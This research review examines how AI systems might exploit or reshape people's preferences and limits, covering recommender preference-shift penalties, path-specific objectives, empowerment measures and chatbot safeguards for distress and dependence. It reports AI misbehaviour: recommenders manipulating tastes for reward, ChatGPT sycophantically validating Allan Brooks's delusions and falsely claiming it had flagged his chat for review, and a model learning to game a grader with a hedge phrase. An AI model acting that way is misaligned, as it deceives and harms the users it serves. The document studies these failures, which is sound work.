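Suppose a free Saturday is worth 10 to Maya and the pay for the shift is worth 6. If the assistant asks at breakfast, she declines and gets 10. If it asks at ten in the evening, she accepts and gets 6, so asking then has a regret of 4. If the assistant instead tells her truthfully that the pay has doubled, and she accepts because the shift is now worth 12, the regret is zero. Armstrong and Mindermann reason the same way to separate informative advertisements from manipulative ones.

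The definition has no natural starting point, so a system that could have made Maya perfectly rational and did not would also count as overriding her preferences. They acknowledge that the definition also leaves out self-determination. A system that made all of Maya's decisions for her and always chose what she would want on reflection would cause no regret. They conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

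A system that is unsure what a person wants can score higher by changing those wants, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose Leo gets 10 by acting on his own wishes, and the system could turn him into someone who wants only endless reruns. That outcome would be worth 100 if reruns were his real wish, but 9 by his present wishes. If the system gives the new wish a 2% chance of being the real one, changing him is worth 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 9 = 10.82, which is more than leaving him alone. Low expected regret is therefore not enough as a training objective, and researchers have looked for ways to restrict how a system may earn its reward.

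### Penalising changes in taste

A recommender can raise engagement by finding what a user likes or by changing what they like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalizing the recommender for such changes.

One method first trains a user model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked. The model estimates a person's current tastes, predicts their next pick from a new list, adds that pick to the record and repeats. A company can use the model to simulate how people's tastes would change under a recommender it has not yet released.

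Training then scores each item a person picks by the tastes they have when they pick it, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed from a random feed. The researchers call changes under a random feed "natural" because they use that feed as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

For example, suppose Leo values guitar lessons at 6 and poker streams at 1. A few weeks of poker would raise poker to 9, while a random feed would raise it only to 2. Guitar lessons would stay at 6 either way. A recommender that counts only current engagement ranks poker higher, 9 to 6. One that adds all three scores gives poker 9 + 1 + 2 = 12 and guitar lessons 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so it shows Leo the lessons.

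Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose tastes could change. The table gives average totals over each simulated person's visit.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

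Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards tastes that made them more predictable. What they ended up watching had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

These recommenders trained on the simulated people directly, and training with the learned user model worked nearly as well. However, the learned model overestimated the sum of the three scores for the recommender without a penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company that used it to judge how badly its existing feed was doing would have underestimated the problem.

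The researchers built the simulation so that the system would gain by changing people's tastes, and they do not know whether real tastes behave this way. The main objection is that the penalty also discourages welcome changes. If Leo had never cared about the guitar, a feed that got him interested would lose points for it. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they want to flag any change they have no particular reason to trust.

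The penalty also does little about limits that people already have. The method infers tastes from choices, using a version of the Boltzmann model. If Leo already watches videos past midnight because he can't stop, the method will count late videos among his starting tastes, and all three scores will favour more of them. Unlike the two-selves model, the method doesn't separately represent what he wants on reflection.

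### Whose judgement counts when preferences change

Scoring a feed by Leo's old tastes assumes that they should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

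They let a person's reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. Maya can then evaluate the same shift differently when she is tired than when she is rested, and the designer has to choose which evaluation the system should serve.

In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores zero, any such system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

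Judging everything by Bob's original opinion would prevent this, but it can fail other people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| What the system serves | What can go wrong |
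|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
| The person's judgement at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so even quick manipulation pays |
| The person's judgement at the start | The person cannot grow, or ends up like Derek |
| The judgements they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still push Derek into poetry |
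| Their judgement at each moment, with no effect on how their preferences develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Their judgement of the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

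Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only a short way ahead has fewer ways to influence people and less time to benefit from it, but it also misses delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. Planning further ahead lets the system account for those harms, but it also makes slow manipulation worthwhile. The researchers examine a simple class of cases in which a person can undergo one irreversible change. They prove that a system that serves the person's judgement at each moment will always bring the change about if the changed person gives higher ratings on average and the system plans far enough ahead.

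The most cautious objective, in the last row of the table, permits a policy only if

value of the policy to version θ ≥ value of doing nothing to version θ, for every version θ of the person.

Suppose Leo's phone follows a rule against making any version of him worse off. At noon he wants the phone to lock at midnight, but by one in the morning he no longer wants it locked. Any lock would make one version of him worse off, so the phone does nothing and he keeps watching. The rule stops the system from adding to his problem, but also from helping him with it.

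The evidence here comes from proofs and invented cases, which show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. The mathematics also provides no way to tell which influence is legitimate. The numbers could be the same if Bob's example involved exercise classes that he dreaded at first and then loved, rather than conspiracy theories, yet most people would welcome that change. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

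### Removing the incentive to change someone's mood

Another approach lets a system affect a person's mood but does not reward it for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what a good state of it would be and a system could easily cause harm by manipulating it. Political beliefs and a person's mood may be examples.

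To score an action, the system first predicts how the delicate variable would develop under a harmless default action. It then calculates the reward of the action being scored as if the variable had developed that way. The objective is called "path-specific" because, in a diagram of cause and effect, it counts only the action's effects that reach the reward along paths that avoid the delicate variable.

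In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but someone is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific agent scores this plan as if the person were still in the way, so the plan earns no reward and the agent takes the long route.

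Suppose an extra reminder from Maya's assistant would tire her and raise the chance that she accepts the next request from 60% to 80%. An ordinary assistant counts the extra 20 points in favour of sending the reminder. A path-specific assistant uses 60% in its calculation either way, so it gains nothing by tiring her.

But if the person on the path falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent does take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. In Maya's case, the objective removes the assistant's reason to tire her out, but if she comes home exhausted from another job, the assistant still gains by asking her then. This is a serious gap, because systems don't cause most of the limits they could exploit.

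The researchers tested the method in a simulation with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. Path-specific training slowed the drift in readers' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It left their loyalty to the site almost unchanged, as intended, because the researchers had not classed loyalty as delicate.

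Tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they repeated the same topics. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that influence without a purpose is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, but say stability is hard to prove. Attention is probably less stable, since a hundred reminders sent for innocent reasons can still exhaust someone.

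An outside check would also be difficult. When decisions take several steps, designers cannot learn from experiments alone how the delicate variable would have changed under the default action, so they have to simulate it or make further assumptions.

### Preserving options instead of inferring goals

A system could also try to keep people's options open. Since 2005, researchers have used the term "empowerment" for a measure of how far someone's actions determine what happens next. If Maya can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the assistant's plans leave her only two, it falls to 1 bit. The measure doesn't depend on which outcome she prefers, so the system doesn't have to infer her reward function.

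Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants, which often keep writing after they can no longer tell what the programmer wants. From a random point in a program, their method finds the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest that much and then stop. They reason that predictable text gives little information about where the program is going, so programmers give up little influence by not typing it themselves. The link to empowerment is loose, because predictability gives only an estimated upper bound on it.

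In tests on 554 programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer, an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative. In a double-blind study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using it more than an untrained assistant whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, though, and participants may simply have liked that. In the simulated tests, shorter suggestions alone did not produce as many working programs as this assistant did.

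Predictability is a poor guide to which decisions people would be happy to hand over. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could detect when a person would predictably take an action and do it for them automatically. Programmers who approve 97% of an agent's requests are very predictable, partly because some have stopped reading the requests. Their approvals would pass the 80% threshold from the simulated tests, so the agent would take over the decisions people pay least attention to.

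The same mathematics can also measure the AI's own power. The 2025 paper *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* uses it to estimate how strongly an agent steers its surroundings, as a sign of how capable the agent is. Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would make it seek power in general.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined whether the preference models that companies use to train chatbots favour replies that could disempower users. It argues that if these models mainly capture immediate satisfaction, standard training may not reliably reduce such replies, and it proposes that new preference models include empowerment as a training signal. However, the study's automated grader sometimes rated identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on that grader's ratings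 could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Empowering one person can take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moves boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursues other goals. In 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues compare this to a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few good meeting rooms. Similarly, if Maya's assistant arranged every convenient swap for her, Tom might have none left.

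Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to account for both bystanders and people's limits. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would actually achieve it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

power = log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Squaring gives extra weight to goals that the person can achieve reliably. The table applies the formula to Leo, with invented probabilities, only two goals and no discount.

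| Leo's phone | Asleep by midnight, if he wants that | Watching late, if he wants that | Sum of C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.3 | 1 | 1.09 |
| A lock he can choose to set each evening | 0.9 | 1 | 1.81 |
| A lock he cannot refuse | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The optional lock gives Leo the most power and the compulsory one the least. The original measure of empowerment would not detect his difficulty, because it assumes he will make the best use of the actions available to him, and nothing physically prevents him from putting down the phone.

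To protect bystanders, Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favours the weakest. In a simple version of their formula, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of −log₂(2⁻² + 2⁻²) = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the score is only 0.68. An assistant would therefore lower its score by giving Maya options at Tom's expense if Tom already had fewer.

Their paper offers proofs and worked cases but no experiments. The main difficulty is that C depends on how people would behave if they had each goal, and this mapping from goals to behaviour is the planner. The method does not require knowing whether Leo wants to sleep, but it does require knowing how likely he is to succeed if he wants to. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, neither can be inferred from his behaviour alone.

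### Whether to act on an inferred weakness

A system trained with any of these objectives might still infer that someone is tired, lonely or easily tempted. People disagree about whether it should act on that inference.

One view is that doing so is disrespectful, even when kindly meant. Part of running your own life is deciding when you are fit to make a decision. If the assistant infers that Maya is tired and quietly gives the shift to someone else, it makes that decision for her and gives her no chance to dispute it. She could reasonably object even if she would have regretted taking the shift. Such inferences are often wrong, which strengthens the objection, but it would still apply if the assistant were always right. The objection is much weaker if the assistant only holds the request until breakfast, because Maya can still choose.

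On this view, path-specific objectives are attractive because they don't give the system a goal for Maya's mood. Empowerment is also attractive, as long as the system doesn't treat a predictable answer as permission. The least acceptable objective is a set of "correct" preferences chosen by designers. The penalty on changes in taste can also be criticized, because the company decides which changes are safe and users may never learn what it held back.

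The opposing view is that ignoring a known weakness is negligent. The assistant has to send its request at some time, and any time it picks will affect the outcome. If its developer knows that tired people find it hard to refuse, letting it ask at ten in the evening is a choice, and Maya's "yes" does not excuse it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue more generally that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should take responsibility for how they do so. They point out that public health campaigns try to change the desire to smoke, and that bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those that result from coercion or illness.

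This argument is strongest when the danger is serious and the evidence is good. Few people would want a car to stay silent to protect a sleeping driver's privacy. The argument is weaker when a program is scheduling a Saturday shift and has only the speed of a few replies to go on. A doctor who doubts that a patient can consent can examine the patient and is accountable for mistakes. A duty to accommodate people's weaknesses would also give companies a reason to look for them, and companies could use what they find to sell things.

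Anyone who accepts the charge of negligence should find path-specific objectives inadequate, because they let a system exploit tiredness it did not cause. They should also find the penalty on changes in taste too narrow, since Leo may have had trouble stopping before he saw the feed. The rule that no version of a person may end up worse off often requires the system to do nothing. Heitzig and Potham's measure does better because it explicitly represents what people want to do but fail to do.

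A middle position is that people should set their own limits, or at least confirm the ones a system has inferred. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes evaluating AI agents partly by whether they stay within limits that users define. It accepts that an agent may sometimes have to slow down, offer alternatives or ask for confirmation, even if that makes it less efficient. Maya could set quiet hours herself. If she hadn't, the assistant could show her how often she had reversed a late-night answer by morning and offer to hold late-night requests in future. She could then correct a wrong guess, and the assistant could help her without acting in secret.

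All four proposals could use this kind of information. Leo could tell a recommender that he wants to get into the guitar, so that the change no longer counts against the recommender. Alice could say which of her instructions should win when they conflict. Maya could declare her tiredness off limits, though a path-specific objective would need an extra rule against choosing moments when she is already tired. Heitzig and Potham's measure directly reflects the benefit of letting people set their own limits, since Leo has more power with a lock he controls than with one he can't refuse.

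Setting or confirming a limit also takes capacity. Alice may cancel her rule as soon as she is hungry, unless it has a delay like the ones Allcott and colleagues tested for time limits. A delay doesn't help people who are unaware of their limits and never make a rule, and asking them repeatedly about their limits adds to their burden. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that a question's wording can change the preference a person expresses, so a company that wants to keep sending late requests could probably find a wording that gets Maya to agree.

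## Chatbots that try to notice distress, dependence and overuse

Chatbot companies have tried inferring people's limits and letting people set their own. OpenAI uses people's messages and behaviour to estimate whether they are in distress, too attached to ChatGPT or under 18. Anthropic lets users of its chatbot, Claude, choose quiet hours and break reminders. These measures can fail because nobody detects that a person is struggling, or because nothing useful happens after detection, which a better detector wouldn't fix.

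### Looking for rare signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table applies these percentages to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
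|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of planning or intending suicide | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improve. It defines each sign in a detailed guide, and the one for attachment distinguishes healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone like Leo, who chats with ChatGPT every evening and still sees his friends, should not count towards the estimate. He probably should if he starts cancelling on them to keep chatting, but this may not be apparent from his chats unless he mentions it.

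Because these signs are so rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people who show signs of planning suicide and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a group of a million users, 1,500 show such signs. The detector would flag 1,350 of them and 9,985 other people, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. A stricter detector might wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else but catch only 60% of the people who show signs. Nearly half of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 600 people instead of 150.

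OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms in order to find more of the people at risk. Its post doesn't give the detectors' rates of false alarms or missed cases. It reports how often ChatGPT's replies met the company's guidelines in difficult test conversations, which doesn't measure how many people in distress OpenAI finds. Between the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a later one, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

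An automated grader produced those scores. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, although they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so even perfect detection would not settle how ChatGPT should respond.

### What happens after a warning sign

ChatGPT can respond to a warning sign by showing a crisis line or suggesting a break, and OpenAI can switch the conversation to a model it considers safer. Some signs involve ordinary limits such as tiredness. For example, THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to detect when people say they feel invincible after going without sleep.

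Other signs are clear only in combination. Someone might sound hopeless on Monday and ask a question on Thursday that would be harmless from anyone else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry such context between conversations for a limited time. In difficult tests involving suicide and self-harm, the update that introduced them increased safe replies by 39%. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

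The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. They leave out dependence, although it can take weeks to develop and may be hard to see in any single conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose in advance a friend or relative who can be alerted in a crisis. If automated monitoring finds a worrying conversation about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this contact and suggests ways for the user to start talking to the contact. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat.

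Human review should remove many false alarms, and getting users' consent in advance addresses much of the worry about paternalism. But the feature protects only people who set it up before they needed it and whose contact agreed to take part.

Even if a chatbot detects distress, just warning the user may achieve little. In 2025, the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that people can easily ignore crisis messages. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told the newsletter that a button connecting people directly to help might work better. According to The Independent, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on a podcast that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to get a warning through to people on the edge of a psychotic break.

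### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT led Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and encouraged him to build a personal energy shield. This went on for nearly a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

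Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, later ran some of the company's own classifiers on Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on ChatGPT at the time, so it either failed to use a detector that would probably have caught the problem or failed to act on what the detector found. The classifiers' task was fairly easy because they judged what ChatGPT wrote and did not have to infer Brooks's state of mind. However, a high rate of agreement is not enough to identify a delusion. ChatGPT agreed too readily with many people that spring, as its withdrawn GPT-4o update had shown, so OpenAI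 would have needed to know the rates in ordinary conversations before deciding what rate should trigger an alert.

Once Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to tell OpenAI himself, so the company no longer needed a detector to learn of his case. ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm, and the team replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, it sent a general message about chatbot errors. He wrote again with more evidence, but Adler found no sign that anyone who could change the product had read it.

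Brooks's case does not show how common such episodes are. Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) describes 19 real transcripts in which chatbots comforted people and validated mistaken beliefs without challenging them. These transcripts are enough to establish a pattern, but they do not show how often it occurs.

### When longer conversations go wrong

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, studied how problems develop from one reply to the next. They had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or becoming closer to the chatbot. They tested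 each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

A second language model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Scores were lower for simulated users who had the same aims but no vulnerability. The harmful replies often looked supportive. For example, agreeing with someone's interpretation of events may comfort most people but can strengthen a false belief in a person with psychosis.

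The researchers then tested whether one better reply could change what followed. Within a conversation, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one, then compared how the conversation continued from each version. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. Making the user's previous message calmer also improved the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot was partly following the user's lead.

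A company could therefore check each reply and rewrite a bad one before the user sees it. Like Adler's analysis, this relies on what the chatbot writes and doesn't require diagnosing the user. But the scores don't show whether the chatbot missed the user's vulnerability or recognised it and agreed anyway.

Some of the rise in scores may also come from the test's design, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a bad reply and may have applied more pressure as the conversation got longer. The University of Oxford notes that the results do not estimate how often such problems occur in ordinary use. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the extra safeguards that companies may add to their apps. The scores for single replies are rough. Their correlation with clinicians' ratings was 0.49, though this was slightly higher than the correlation between two clinicians (0.41).

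Newer models generally did better, apart from xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, average score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

In a separate test of five models with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion, the safer models became more cautious as the conversation continued, according to 404 Media. More recent OpenAI figures, reported in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, show that the company's newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The article also cites research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce,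 which found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence.

Even a 1% failure rate matters to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours. If failures were independent, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At a failure rate of 14%, the chance would be 78% after ten replies. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, though, so more people would see none and some would see many.

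### Wanting more while enjoying it less

Dependence is harder to recognise than a crisis, because a person who returns every day may simply like the product. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tried to separate liking a chatbot from wanting it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports their two trials, which included 3,534 British adults in total. In one, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

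The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of a Llama model. The warmest claimed to have feelings and experiences and tried to build a friendship, while the coldest was formal and avoided friendship. They randomly assigned people to versions, and also assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. Yet people who used the warm versions reported more sadness about conversations ending and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points. When people had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

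The trials found no benefit to well-being from the warm versions. Depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection were much the same whichever version people used. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect also shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed. About 45% came to like and want the chatbot more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. A company that looked only at usage might be unable to tell these groups apart. It would have to ask people repeatedly how much they were enjoying the chatbot, since a good rating in the first week is weak evidence of how they feel in the fourth.

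The 23% figure covers every version of the chatbot, and ordinary fluctuations would put some people in the group, so it is not a rate of addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Comparing warm versions for personal conversations with cold versions for political ones, it was one more for every 11 people. Sadness about parting rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been a normal response to an ending.

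People in the trials became most attached to a moderately warm version and less attached to the warmest. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to that moderate version. Companies could therefore reduce the risk by making chatbots somewhat less personal for everyone, without first identifying who is dependent. Participants came to like the colder versions more over time, but a company that relied on first impressions would probably reject those versions.

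Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT researchers, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to the New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

The same uncertainty applies to a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24, reported in PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026). Those who had used chatbots for mental health support were more likely to have clinically significant depression or anxiety. Those who had done so in the past month were also more likely to turn to friends or family, so chatbots may not simply be replacing people.

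### Quiet hours and break reminders

Anthropic leaves users to judge their own use of Claude. Its *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced Reflect, a dashboard that shows people when they use Claude and what for. Reflect also asks questions, such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. People can set quiet hours or a reminder to take a break after a certain amount of daily use. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) points out that chatbots raise the same questions about healthy use as social media, with even more intimate data.

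Claude relies on settings that users choose, rather than inferring from their messages that it is time to stop. If Leo sets quiet hours from 11 p.m. and opens Claude at 1 a.m., he sees a reminder that he had set this time aside, and he can press "Continue" to dismiss it. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes the settings as light friction, not a hard lock.

This lets Leo's decision at one in the morning override the one he made earlier. A compulsory wait of a few minutes, like the delays that Allcott and colleagues tested for social media, would give some weight to both. An advantage of quiet hours is that Leo can easily check whether they work, which he could not do with a hidden estimate of his tiredness. But they don't help someone who never opens the settings.

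The dashboard is designed to give less detail about the conversations that might matter most. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, topics related to distress never come first and never have counts or percentages, though support resources may appear alongside them. This avoids showing people a chart that could upset them, but someone who spent most of October telling Claude they were lonely would not learn from the recap how much of the month that took up.

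OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (October 2026). The article mentions no comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder. The reminders worked well if only 10% of those would have stopped within five minutes, but had little effect if 45% would have.

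OpenAI could test whether its reminders help by withholding some at random, as HeartSteps did with its walking suggestions. A reminder can end a conversation without reducing anyone's use over the week, so OpenAI would also need to check whether people came back an hour later, and whether they slept more or felt better.

Chatbots may also remind people that they are talking to a machine, as some laws now require. Some researchers argued in 2026 that these reminders can hurt isolated users. A person who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else probably already knows it is a machine. The reminder draws their attention to their lack of company, perhaps just after they have admitted something painful.

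The trials by Kirk and colleagues offer some indirect support for this argument. Most participants did not believe that AI was conscious, so many would have learned nothing from such a reminder. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. But the researchers did not test reminders or focus on isolated people. A plain statement of what a chatbot is and what it cannot do might be useful for someone like Brooks, who had come to trust a chatbot's claims about itself.

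Timing and wording probably matter more than the fact itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That is kinder than a fixed notice, although a person with no friends might still find it painful.

### Guessing who is under 18

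OpenAI also tries to detect when a user is a child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates age from a person's behaviour and account information. If the model flags someone as possibly under 18, OpenAI can move them to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits conversations on sensitive topics and allows parental controls.

The age estimates can change, so an adult may suddenly be moved to the teenage version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults in this position receive an email and can have the restrictions removed by verifying their age. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has little reason to complain, so OpenAI will hear more about the adults it wrongly restricts than about the children it misses.

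Correctly identifying a teenager also achieves little if the protections fail. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than a dozen accounts. It found that alerts often reached parents late or not at all when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

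If OpenAI is right, its system may have recognised the danger but had no active connection to a parent. If Common Sense Media is right, the system may need weeks of evidence before it recognises a danger. A parent who gets no message cannot tell whether the system missed a danger, recognised one but could not reach them, or had nothing to report.

### Attachment as a product

A company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer has a reason not to look closely for dependence. A flat monthly subscription weakens this conflict of interest, because each extra hour of use adds computing costs and no revenue. But the conflict remains, because a person who is sad to say goodbye to a chatbot is less likely to cancel.

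The companies reply that their products should support people's lives outside the chat. OpenAI instructs its models to respect users' relationships with other people, and it published its figures on teenagers partly to show that most use is moderate. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. Anthropic presents Reflect as a way for people to decide whether their time with Claude fits their goals. These aims are reasonable, but the companies choose which figures to publish, and readers can learn little about the heaviest 2% of users from an average.

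OpenAI has also made some changes that users may not have wanted, such as retiring GPT-4o, a model that the Wall Street Journal associated with several cases of serious harm. The newspaper counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though other AI models were implicated in some of these cases. Digital Trends, which summarised the report, notes that these links do not prove that the chatbot caused the deaths. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, and OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

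The conflict is sharper for companies that sell companionship. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and its users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the service, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). In 2024, a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, died after becoming attached to one of its characters, and his mother sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who alleged that the chatbots had harmed their children (IBTimes UK, *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*), though a settlement does not establish what caused a death.

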